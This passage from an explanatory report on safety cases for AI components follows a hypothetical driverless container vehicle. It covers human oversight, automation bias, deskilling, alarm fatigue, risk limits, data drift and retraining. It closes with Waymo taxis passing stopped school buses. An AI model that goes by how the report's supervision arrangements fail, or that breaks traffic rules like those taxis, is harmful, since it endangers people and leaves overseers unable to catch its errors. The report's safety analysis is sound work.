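or 4.25 seconds here. The operator doesn't get all of that time. If the video is 2 seconds old, the vehicle is only 9 m away when the screen shows the worker at 15 m. Suppose that deciding, pressing the button and sending the command take another second. That leaves 1.25 seconds for the operator to look at the right video and notice the worker.

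An operator who watches four vehicles and looks at each video for 3 seconds returns to the same video every 12 seconds. Even if the operator never overlooks a visible worker, they will look in time in only (3 + 1.25)/12, or about 35 per cent, of cases. At 1.5 m/s the longest delay rises to 9.6 seconds, and the operator would look in time in about 80 per cent of cases. Lowering the speed would therefore improve this safeguard more than telling the operator to concentrate.

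The operator also depends on the vehicle's camera, so mud on the lens can hide a worker from both the detector and the operator. A fixed camera at the crossing would solve that problem, but heavy rain could still blind the scanner and both cameras. Multiplying the three miss rates would therefore repeat the mistake in the fault tree's *pq*, which treats the misses as independent.

### In command, in the loop, on the loop

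Writers on AI name three levels of human oversight. Adelard credits them to an "EU AI Safety Act", and its reference leads to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. That article requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, but it does not define the three levels. They appear together in the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which defines them differently from Adelard. An independent expert group set up by the European Commission published the guidelines on 8 April 2019, according to Ó Fathaigh's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

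| Label | Adelard's definition | The expert group's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-command | The AI acts only on request and performs only specified tasks | A person oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider effects on society, and decides when and how to use it, if at all |
| Human-in-the-loop | A person mediates all decisions or the key ones | A person can intervene in every decision cycle |
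| Human-on-the-loop | A person supervises and intervenes when necessary | A person can intervene during the design and monitors the system in operation |

The definitions differ most on "in command". A site manager who keeps the vehicles parked in fog and otherwise lets them run is in command by the expert group's definition. Adelard's definition would also require the vehicles to wait for a request before each job. A safety case that claims "a human is in command" should therefore state who can give which command, and when.

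One person can also have two of these roles. The remote operator is on the loop while the vehicle drives and in the loop when it waits for release. Adelard considers human-in-the-loop the most realistic level for nuclear uses, with human-in-command for more critical applications or a trial period. Human-in-the-loop may work for advice to a control room, where a decision can take minutes, but the expert group warned that intervening in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. For example, nobody can approve each result if the vehicle's detector processes ten images a second.

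### Following wrong advice

An operator who has enough time may still accept a wrong output. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. Some of the clearest measurements of it come from studies of radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

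| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study is three years old, but later progress in AI doesn't make it obsolete, because it measured how people respond to advice and the researchers supplied the suggestions themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the percentages directly to practice because no deployed tool was involved. The 30 per cent error rate is also far higher than a hospital should accept. Rarer errors could make readers more trusting, so the effect in practice might be smaller or larger.

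The table compares right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a study of a different task, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

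Without such a comparison, a study can overstate the bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts an answer as biased if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake without the AI.

Experience fully protected readers in the aneurysm study but only partly in the mammography study. The aneurysm study had so few readers that its result is weak evidence that experts are safe. Warnings may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

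None of these readers had to react within seconds, and the aneurysm study tested only false alarms. On the container site, the dangerous error is a missing box, which is easier to overlook than a wrong one. These experiments are therefore good reason to expect over-reliance, but they don't provide a figure for a fault tree.

Adelard lists several causes of overreliance on the AI that a site could look for. Users may assume that the AI works equally well on every input, or that it has considered everything they can see themselves. They may doubt their own ability at a difficult task. They may also have learned to trust the system on easy cases, or before conditions changed. For example, an operator who has watched the detector find workers in orange vests all summer has little evidence that it will find workers in grey raincoats in November.

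### Losing the skill

Adelard expects operators to be able, in a sense, to do the AI's task themselves. It also notes that an owner may buy AI to employ cheaper, less skilled operators, who might not be able to do so. Even skilled operators could lose that ability if they rarely work without the AI.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find growths in the colon. In the three months before the AI arrived, endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

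The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points to the workload (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Endoscopists who are 74 per cent busier might find fewer adenomas whether or not they use AI.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

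| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. But these results are quite uncertain. For the experienced endoscopists, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. In the less experienced group, three endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

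Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so a loss of skill might fade once the AI is gone. The Polish conditions are closer to those of an operator, who has to catch the AI's errors while it is running. Even if operators regained their skill after the owner removed the detector, the loss would still have weakened the safeguard while the site relied on it.

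AI may also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) concluded that training with AI improved endoscopists' later performance, but the study compared only six people.

People may lose skill because they search less when they have AI assistance. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which users' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI assisted them. A remote operator may similarly look at the boxes and neglect the rest of the video. The site could have operators search recorded videos without boxes for a few minutes each week. This would give them practice without risk and show whether their ability to find workers was declining.

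### After too many false alarms

The opposite problem is that operators ignore good advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a statement by five radiology societies, calls this *algorithmic aversion*. According to Adelard, people may stop responding to a sensor that often raises false alarms, even when an alarm is genuine. They may also lose confidence in an AI if they see it fail early on at something they consider simple.

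The monitor considered earlier, which raised 10 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones a year, would encourage this reaction. If each alarm takes 20 seconds to check, the operator spends less than a minute a day on each vehicle, and so should have time to check them all. But an operator who dismisses every alarm without looking is right 99 per cent of the time and gets almost no feedback that doing so is dangerous.

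There is less experimental evidence here for under-reliance than for over-reliance. In the Norwegian trial, AI did not improve the experienced endoscopists' results. Pedersen and colleagues mention aversion as a possible reason but did not measure it. They also report that some endoscopists found the system's sound signal disturbing and that false markings could be exhausting.

Designers can reduce the problem by changing what happens when the operator does nothing. If an alarm only displays a message, the vehicle continues at 3 m/s until someone responds. If the alarm slows the vehicle and the operator has to approve the return to full speed, ignoring the alarm only delays a container. Operators might start approving without looking, so the designers would have to examine the approval command too.

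### What an explanation can do

Designers often hope that an explanation will help operators judge the AI's output. Adelard considers an explanation appropriate only if it is correct and the operator can understand it. It judges that current "explainable AI" methods do not meet this standard, except for simpler models such as decision trees, whose steps a person can follow.

Explanations are especially hard to use when the detector misses a worker. Some tools highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an output, but if the detector has found nobody, there is no box for the operator to ask about. The operator also could not read an explanation in 1.25 seconds.

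Medical Xpress (2023) reports three suggestions from Dratsch for reducing automation bias: show the probability of each output, teach users how the system reasons, and make them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities is risky if they are only raw confidence scores. An operator might feel safer ignoring a worker labelled "98 per cent pallet" than one with no label. Training is more promising if it covers the conditions in which the detector has failed. Staff can learn these from test results without knowing how the detector reasons.

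Simple instruments can also help. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of a car's speedometer, which measures speed more accurately than the driver can perceive it. The remote operator could use a display showing the video's age, the vehicle's stopping distance and any recent change to the detector. None of these shows why the detector missed someone, but an operator who sees "2 seconds old" in large red text knows not to trust a path that looks clear.

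Explanations are more useful once the vehicle has stopped. Adelard recommends keeping logs and letting users trace results to the data behind them and restore the system to an earlier trusted state. An engineer reviewing the stored images could find that the last four workers the system missed were all carrying panels. The operator could then keep the vehicle away from the panel store while the supplier looked for the cause.

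### Who takes the blame

Critics object that many supervisors are only nominal. Adelard notes that organisations often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", who takes responsibility for problems that the AI caused and that the person could not easily have identified. Manheim and Homewood write that people provide only "a veneer of human oversight" when their job is to approve a computer's decisions in a system that was not designed to take their judgment into account.

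On the container site, a job description might say that the operator "is responsible for stopping the vehicle in an emergency". An operator watching four videos would look in time in about a third of emergencies. If a worker were hurt in one of the others, an investigator could truthfully write that the operator failed to press the button. But whoever assigned four vehicles to one operator had already decided that the operator would miss most such emergencies.

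Adelard recommends documenting who is responsible for each task, and distinguishes role, moral, legal and causal responsibility. In this example, the operator's role includes pressing the button, and the manager's staffing decision is a cause of the injury. Legal liability depends on the country's law. Separating these questions makes it harder to answer them all by naming the last person who could have acted, as with the safety driver in Tempe.

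Accountability may still be useful despite this objection. Dratsch may be right that radiologists check a suggestion more carefully when they feel answerable for the result. They have the image in front of them and can take another minute. But an operator who lacks the time, the view or the authority to act can't prevent the collision by feeling more responsible for it.

### When supervision works

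Adelard argues that supervision is effective only if the operator can recognise when to intervene and can then bring the system to a safe state. Manheim and Homewood accept that people in the loop can control a system well, but they want the particular arrangement to be deliberately designed and backed by a substantive argument that it works. They distinguish *control*, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures, from *oversight*, which includes governance and reviews after the event. A manager who reads the stop log every Friday provides oversight, but this can't prevent an injury earlier in the week.

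The operator's two jobs on the site differ greatly by this standard. In emergency braking, the operator has about a second to notice a worker. A vehicle awaiting release is already in its safe state and can stay there while the operator looks for workers. The owner could add a fixed camera with a live view of the crossing, and the vehicle could reject the release unless its scanner also detected a clear path. The operator would still need permission to keep containers waiting. With these changes, the safety case could give the operator some credit for safe releases and little or none for emergency stops.

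The owner could extend this to crossings with a poor view, where the vehicle would stop every time and wait for approval. If it passed such crossings 100 times a day and each approval took 20 seconds, the operator would spend about 33 minutes a day on approvals for each vehicle. In an open yard, the vehicle could continue without approval. Manheim and Homewood consider such *variable autonomy* potentially useful where the person can understand the situation and exercise judgment quickly enough.

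The owner can measure how often operators wrongly release a vehicle. Staff could place a dummy behind a stopped trolley, hide its box on the screen and record whether the operator releases the vehicle. By the rule used earlier for miss rates, 30 correct refusals in a row would give 95 per cent confidence only that operators wrongly release the vehicle in fewer than about one in ten such cases. This holds only if the tests resemble ordinary work. Operators who expect a test will search more carefully than they do on an ordinary night shift, so staff should place the dummies without notice and on every shift.

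## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The scanner, the monitors and the operator prevent most but not all collisions on the container site. The owner has to decide whether to run the vehicle with the remaining risk, and the safety case has to justify that decision. According to Adelard, a safety case can include the claim that the rest of the system tolerates the AI component's failures, that other parts of the system stop those failures from causing harm, or that the component removes more risk than it adds. Most systems will need more than one of these claims, because different hazards need different arguments.

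### Tolerating failure

Suppose the owner also buys a learned program that reads the vehicle's log each week and groups similar stops. It has no connection to the brakes, so a wrong grouping can't move the vehicle. Adelard gives logging and diagnostics as examples of functions that may be independent of safety, but it asks for a very careful demonstration of that independence, because people act on the results. The program would affect safety if, for example, it found no stops caused by dirt and an engineer no longer cleaned the camera lens as a result.

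The evidence therefore has to cover the wiring and every use people make of the output. The owner could list these uses and require the engineer to check the raw log before changing any maintenance. Adelard thinks nobody is likely to show such independence for a component with significant autonomy, because showing it requires a list of everything the component might do.

The claim also applies to a component that does affect safety, provided every output it can produce is safe. One example was the program that chose a cruising speed between 1 and 3 m/s. The claim would fail for that program if the bound failed or if someone used the output for something new.

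Adelard suggests owners may want to start with AI that has no safety function. This would give them practice with updates and records, but a year of an AI grouping stops correctly is no evidence of how often a detector misses people.

### Relying on other parts of the system

The owner can't make that claim about the person detector, so they claim instead that the scanner will stop the vehicle when the detector misses someone. The evidence has to show how the scanner performs in those cases. Braking tests with upright dummies in dry weather provide little of this evidence, because some of the misses happen in heavy rain.

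In the earlier calculation, the scanner failed to catch 2.18 of the detector's 20 misses a year, mostly because of shared causes, so the claim holds for about 89 per cent of the misses. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft of the principles its inspectors use to judge safety cases, applies the same reasoning to all redundant devices, because common causes of failure limit their overall reliability however many the designer adds.

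The draft also limits reliance on people as a second line of defence. Equipment should respond automatically to fast faults, and in power reactors no critical safety function should depend on human action within about 30 minutes of a fault, unless the safety case justifies it. A safety case that relied on the remote operator for emergency stops would be far from this practice.

### Removing more risk than it adds

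The owner can justify the 2.18 misses that nothing catches only by arguing that the vehicle would be more dangerous without the AI. This argument works best when the AI takes a person out of danger. Adelard mentions robots that could clean up decommissioned nuclear sites or enter places that are very risky for people. If such a robot works alone in a sealed room, its mistakes may damage equipment, but workers stay outside and avoid a measurable radiation dose.

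The container vehicle is a harder case because the benefit and the risk fall on different people. Drivers no longer have to worry about the vehicle overturning, but the detector's misses endanger workers on foot. A fundamental principle in ONR's draft is that no individual may bear an unacceptable risk of harm. By that principle, no benefit to drivers can compensate for an unacceptable risk to someone on foot.

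The owner needs estimates of the risk with and without the AI for the same site and amount of work. The claim fails if the owner compares the AI with a weak alternative, such as a worn-out forklift with no scanner, or counts benefits that nobody has observed.

### The risk to one worker

Suppose that 1 in 100 of the uncaught misses ends in a collision, because most people see or hear the vehicle and step away, and that 1 in 20 collisions kills the worker. These figures are invented, like the others. With 20 workers on the site, the annual risk of death for each is

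2.18 × (1/100) × (1/20) ÷ 20 ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 18,000. The site would have a collision about once in 46 years and a death about once in 900 years.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive published risk limits in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, and ONR repeats them in its draft. A yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million for both. Between these levels, the risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The vehicle's figure falls in this range, at one-eighteenth of the workers' limit and 55 times the broadly acceptable level.

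The comparison is too favourable to the vehicle, because ONR applies the limits to the risk from all sources and the calculation covers only one hazard of one vehicle. If four such vehicles each met the workers as often, the risk would be 1 in 4,600. The calculation also leaves out workers who step from behind a container too close to the vehicle for any device to help. If that happens four times a year, as assumed earlier, and 1 in 100 of these events also ends in a collision, it adds a risk of 1 in 10,000. Better AI would not remove this added risk, which is nearly twice the risk from the detector's misses.

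Some workers also face a higher risk than the average. If five of the 20 account for 80 per cent of the encounters, each of them has a risk of about 1 in 5,700. Under ONR's draft, formal controls should include the assumptions about who is where and for how long. On this site, one such control could limit the hours one person works beside the route.

### The least certain number

ONR wants best estimates for comparison with the limits because the framework was based on actual industrial data. Some of the inputs here are much easier to estimate than others. In the table, one input changes at a time and the rest stay the same.

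| Input | Value used | How the owner could check it | Other value | Annual risk per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's miss rate | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 encounters without a miss | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,200 |
| Misses that share a cause with the scanner | 10% | About 30 detector misses, all caught by the scanner | 50% | 1 in 4,000 |
| Uncaught misses that end in a collision | 1 in 100 | About 300 uncaught misses without a collision | 1 in 5 | 1 in 920 |
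| Collisions that kill | 1 in 20 | Accident records for similar vehicles | 1 in 5 | 1 in 4,600 |

The share of uncaught misses that end in a collision is the least certain input. At 2.18 uncaught misses a year, the owner would need about 140 years to observe 300 of them, and a direct test would endanger people by driving the vehicle at them. Of these changes, only the change to this share takes the risk above 1 in 1,000. Even if the scanner missed every person the detector missed, the risk would be 1 in 2,000.

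The estimate of 1 in 100 may be too low because it assumes that people usually notice the vehicle. Many of the uncaught misses happen in heavy rain, when workers have their hoods up, look at the ground and can't hear a motor. The rain that keeps both devices from detecting a worker may therefore also keep the worker from noticing the vehicle. The owner could make a rough check by using site video to measure the share of people in heavy rain who look at the vehicle before it starts to brake. If only half of them do, 1 in 100 is hard to defend.

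Using a pessimistic value for every input would avoid accusations of optimism, but the product could be too high to describe the site realistically. ONR accepts reasonably conservative assumptions where a best estimate isn't practicable. It would be sensible to keep best estimates for the inputs the owner can measure, use a cautious value for the collision share, and show both results.

### Why a tolerable risk may still be too high

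A risk of 1 in 18,000 may still be unlawful if the owner could reasonably have made it lower. The owner therefore has to consider the alternatives, including a vehicle with a human driver and a conventional detector. Suppose that a driver misses 1 person in 2,000, and that a conventional radar and the scanner, each working alone, miss 1 in 100. Suppose also that the scanner misses a tenth of the people the driver misses and a tenth of those the radar misses, as it does with the learned detector.

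| Protection | People the scanner must catch each year | Uncaught misses | Annual risk per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner alone | 20,000 | 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Conventional radar and scanner | 200 | 21.8 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Learned detector and scanner | 20 | 2.18 | 1 in 18,000 |
| Driver and scanner | 10 | 1.09 | 1 in 37,000 |

On these figures, the learned detector removes far more risk than it leaves, since the scanner alone would put the workers well above the limit. But the owner can claim only as much of this benefit as the tests support. If the detector has been tested in just 300 encounters, with no misses, the results support a miss rate below 1 in 100 and don't show that it is better than the radar.

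A driven vehicle that also has a scanner is safer still. Comparing the driverless vehicle with a driven one that lacks a scanner would have hidden this. To decide whether the law requires a driver, the owner compares the cost with the benefit. Suppose the owner values preventing a death at £2 million and, for simplicity, ignores injuries. Drivers would prevent 1.09 uncaught misses a year, or 0.00055 deaths, worth about £1,100. If two shifts of drivers cost £70,000 a year, the cost is 64 times the benefit and the owner can reasonably refuse to employ them.

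This comparison also depends on the uncertain share of uncaught misses that end in a collision. If that share were 1 in 5, the drivers would be worth about £22,000 a year and cost only about three times that, so the owner could not dismiss them as easily.

A rain gauge that stops the vehicle in heavy rain is a closer case. In the earlier example, it removed one uncaught miss a year, a benefit worth £1,000. If the gauge and the lost working time cost £1,700 a year, the cost exceeds the benefit but not grossly, so the owner has to fit the gauge.

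An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would allow the owner to leave the gauge out. Lawyers disagree about whether the word "grossly" belongs in the test. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, recalls that in 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". The statute requires only what is reasonably practicable. An owner whose decision depends on a factor of 1.7 should take legal advice or buy the gauge.

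### The two-part nuclear justification

If the vehicle carried nuclear material and its detector were part of a safety system, the owner would also have to justify the software through production excellence and independent confidence-building, as described at the beginning. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, explains what each involves and how much reliability an owner may claim.

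Without a robust justification, ONR generally limits the claim to about 3 failures in every 10 demands. An owner who wants to claim a lower failure rate must provide both parts. Even then, the best figure ONR considers justifiable with current techniques is 1 failure in 10,000 demands for any single computer-based safety system. ONR also tells inspectors to be wary of owners who multiply small claims for several weak systems, because their software may fail together. The proposal to combine three obstacle detectors on a driverless train would face this objection.

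Production excellence requires an unambiguous, comprehensive and verified specification from the earliest stages. The supplier then follows accepted design practice, runs a quality management system and has every function tested by people who took no part in the specification or design. The detector's supplier can do some of this well, such as controlling who labels the images, recording every version of the data and keeping the testers separate from the developers. But it can't supply the comprehensive specification that the rest of the process is supposed to check the product against.

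In independent confidence-building, a separate team examines the finished software, preferably using different methods from the supplier's. One common method is static analysis, in which a program searches the code for faults without running it. Static analysis of the detector would cover the software that runs the model but not the model's weights.

Statistical testing still works in principle. According to ONR, showing a failure rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. At the container site, these tests would take 2.3 years.

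A detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 would fail about 46 times in such a test. According to ONR, a significant number of faults at this stage casts doubt on the whole production process. The owner has to correct the faults, re-examine how the supplier made the product, and then repeat enough of the independent checks. This rule makes sense for conventional software, where each fault is a mistake that somebody could have avoided. But a learned detector produces such failures even when everyone has worked carefully, so under this rule the supplier would have to look for a mistake that may not exist.

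A very long test can't replace the missing specification either. ONR expects less from one part of the case when the other is stronger, but both have to be sound. For now, a nuclear owner would probably have to give the detector little credit. The scanner would then provide almost all the protection, with a risk near 1 in 200 on the example's figures, so the owner would have to slow the vehicle or fence off its route.

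ONR's 2026 draft keeps both parts under the broader name "programmable safety systems". Under the draft, where an owner can't demonstrate the reliability of one system, using diverse systems may lower the reliability target for each, if the design shows that they don't share systematic faults. This is the most promising option for a learned component, but it still requires ruling out shared causes of failure, which is very hard.

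### Standards and rules in transition

Owners of well-established technology normally show that it is safe by following standards and codes of good practice. IET found in 2024 that there were no generally agreed norms of good safety practice for AI. Without them, an owner has to argue from first principles that a system is safe. IET recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is real.

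Several documents now address the gap. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers functional safety and AI in general, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. In September 2024, the UK, Canadian and US nuclear regulators jointly published considerations for developing AI systems for nuclear use. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to judge the remaining risk acceptable, but it sets no numerical limit like the UK's 1 in 1,000. Adelard still describes regulation in this area as emerging, so citing one of these documents is unlikely to settle whether the container vehicle's risk is ALARP.

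ONR expects to publish the final version of its revised principles in December 2026, after a consultation that ran from 27 July to 18 September (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). In the draft, ONR asks owners to tell readers where AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis of a safety case. ONR's summary of the changes (2026) mentions AI only as a tool that helped with the drafting, and lists no new expectations for learned components in a plant.

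The interpretation of these limits may soon change. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. In its March 2026 response, the government promised an independent expert panel to review how regulators and industry interpret the present framework (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, 2026). ONR intends to update its risk framework once it has the panel's findings. An owner who writes a safety case before then should record which limits were used and how close the result came to them, so that a later reader can tell whether a change in the rules would alter the decision.

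## Keeping the analysis valid after deployment

Changes other than new legal limits can also make an accepted safety case out of date. The owner accepted the container vehicle with one version of the detector, on one site, and the analysis holds only while both stay much as they were. The supplier may send a new version of the detector, or the site may change. Some learned components also keep adjusting themselves in use, so a component accepted in May may behave differently in June.

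### More work at dusk

*Data drift* is a change over time that makes operating data differ from the training data. A shift in how often familiar conditions occur is enough to cause it, even without new clothing or equipment.

In the earlier examples, the detector missed about 1 person in 1,000. Suppose that this is an average of two very different rates, 0.05 per cent by day and 1 per cent at dusk, and that 5 per cent of encounters took place at dusk when the owner accepted the vehicle:

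0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 0.1%.

A customer then moves its collections to the late afternoon, and the dusk share rises to 30 per cent:

0.70 × 0.05% + 0.30 × 1% = 0.335%.

| | When accepted | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters a year by day | 19,000 | 14,000 |
| Encounters a year at dusk | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| People the detector misses a year | about 20 | 67 |
| Misses that the scanner doesn't catch | 2.2 | 7.3 |
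| Annual risk of death per worker | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 5,500 |

If the other figures in the calculation stay the same, the risk to each worker has more than tripled, to about 1.8 in 10,000, even though the software has not changed. A reviewer who repeated the supplier's tests would get the same scores.

A laser scanner supplies its own light, so it may catch nearly all the extra misses at dusk. If it caught 99 per cent of them, the risk would be only about 1 in 15,000. But workers may be slower to notice the vehicle in poor light, which would raise the risk. The owner has to check how well both the scanner and the workers detect hazards at dusk before relying on the new total.

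Drift can also change which safeguards the law requires. Suppose lamps at the crossings would make the detector as reliable at dusk as by day, and would cost £5,000 a year. On the values used earlier, they would originally have prevented about £1,000 of harm a year, and the owner could have argued that the cost was grossly disproportionate. After the change they would prevent about £6,200 of harm a year, so the owner has to fit them.

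Counting encounters is the quickest way to notice this change. The site has about 385 a week, and the number at dusk rises from about 19 to 115 in the first week. The detector's own log is good enough for this count, because even a detector that misses 1 per cent of people at dusk records the other 99 per cent.

Misses are much rarer. The scanner catches about 1.5 a month before the change and 5 a month afterwards. If the owner investigates whenever it catches five or more in a month, chance alone causes a false alarm about once in five years, but the owner has only a 55 per cent probability of noticing the drift each month. The count of misses is still worth keeping, because the dusk count helps only if somebody already knows that dusk matters. Misses may be the only sign of a change nobody has thought of, such as grey jackets.

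### Retraining for dusk

Suppose the owner asks for a detector that works better at dusk, and the supplier retrains it with more dusk images. The miss rate at dusk falls from 1 to 0.3 per cent, but the daytime miss rate rises from 0.05 to 0.1 per cent.

| Share of encounters at dusk | Misses a year, old version | Misses a year, new version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 22 |
| 30% | 67 | 32 |

The two versions perform equally well when about 7 per cent of encounters take place at dusk. A supplier's update could therefore make this site safer and another more dangerous. The supplier's test report might show an improvement or a decline, depending on the share of dusk images in the test. The owner needs separate results for day and dusk to tell whether the update makes this site safer.

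The daytime rate rose for the same reason that adding images of ladders could make a detector miss someone with an umbrella. Each change requires a full retest and usually full retraining, so Adelard expects longer development cycles and little scope for quick repairs.

Developers who repeatedly adjust a model in response to test results may fit it to the test. Suppose a supplier trains ten versions that each miss 1 person in 1,000, and tests each on 3,000 encounters. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing without a miss. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 40 per cent. An owner who sees only that version's result would have far less than the 95 per cent confidence it seems to offer. The owner can ask how many versions the supplier tried, and can keep a set of test images that the supplier never sees.

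The owner can also install the new version on the vehicle without connecting it to the brakes, and have someone review every image on which the old and new versions disagree. This reveals new errors under real conditions at little risk, although it won't reveal a person whom both versions miss.

Other parts of the system depend on the old version too, even if nobody has touched them.

| Part | How the new version affects it | What to repeat |
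|---|---|---|
| Monitor for unfamiliar images | It compares each image with internal values stored from the old version | Store new values and reset the threshold |
| Braking software | The new version may take longer to process an image | Measure the delay and recalculate the stopping distance |
| Scanner | The new misses may share more causes with the scanner's | Start counting again how many detector misses it catches |
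| Remote operator | The operator has learned where the old version fails | Brief the operators and repeat the tests with dummies |

If the new version performs badly, the owner will want to restore the old one. Adelard asks developers to keep strict version control of the data, model and software so that they can reproduce the final system. For the vehicle, the record should include the old monitor threshold, since the old detector would not work properly with the new threshold.

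### A component that keeps learning

Some systems keep learning from data during operation. Adelard thinks this can help where conditions change slowly, because the system can adapt to new surroundings and use feedback from operators. But the safety case would have to show that every change the system could make to its own behaviour is safe. Adelard thinks this is probably infeasible in most cases and generally assumes that training ends before deployment.

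If the detector on the container site retrained itself every night, no version would be in use long enough for a test of its miss rate. A test of 3,000 encounters takes eight weeks. In that time the vehicle would go through more than 50 versions, each of which would encounter at most about 55 people.

The new labels can make matters worse if they come from the remote operator's decisions, because the operator and the detector can then reinforce each other's mistakes. Suppose the detector is retrained on the assumption that the path was clear whenever the operator released the vehicle. If the operator overlooks a worker in a dim image and releases the vehicle, the detector trains on that image as an example of an empty path and becomes slightly more likely to miss workers in similar images. It then draws fewer boxes on the screen at dusk, so the operator has less reason to suspect that anyone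 is there.

Continuous learning is easier to justify where every possible output is safe. The program that chose a cruising speed between 1 and 3 m/s could keep learning, because conventional software enforces the limits whatever the program has learned. For the detector, the sensible compromise is to keep collecting images but send them to the supplier, who releases a new version a few times a year, so the owner can test each version.

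### Approving changes in advance

After approving a product, a regulator has to decide which later changes need a new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers settle part of this question beforehand. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes its planned changes, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024.

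A similar plan for the vehicle's detector could allow retraining on dusk images, provided the miss rate falls at dusk and doesn't rise by day. The update described above would fail the daytime condition, although it would more than halve the misses at this site. The supplier would then have to ask for permission, and somebody outside the company could weigh the gain at dusk against the loss by day. The plan protects only the groups its writers thought of. Separate limits for day and dusk, for example, might not catch an update that began to miss the few wheelchair users on the site.

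A change control plan also doesn't address drift, since the manufacturer hasn't changed the product. The EU's AI Act covers this with duties that continue after sale. Article 72 will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system will also have to monitor it and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, suspend its use and tell the provider. Both duties matter in the dusk example because the supplier knows the detector is weak at dusk, but only the owner knows the collections have moved.

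Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone may have died as a result. Serious incidents include outcomes such as death, serious injury and serious damage to property. A vehicle stopping just short of a worker would not normally qualify, so the owner and supplier would have to agree separately to share reports of near misses.

The Act also partly follows the FDA's approach. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change to a continuously learning system doesn't count as substantial if the provider specified it in advance and included it in the first assessment. To qualify, the provider of a detector that retrained itself every night would have to describe changes that nobody can predict.

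### Waymo and the school buses

When a US school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and Texas law requires other drivers to stop. In 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to stop. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, opened an investigation in October after an incident in Georgia. According to NHTSA, the car came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near children getting off, and then drove past the stop arm. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

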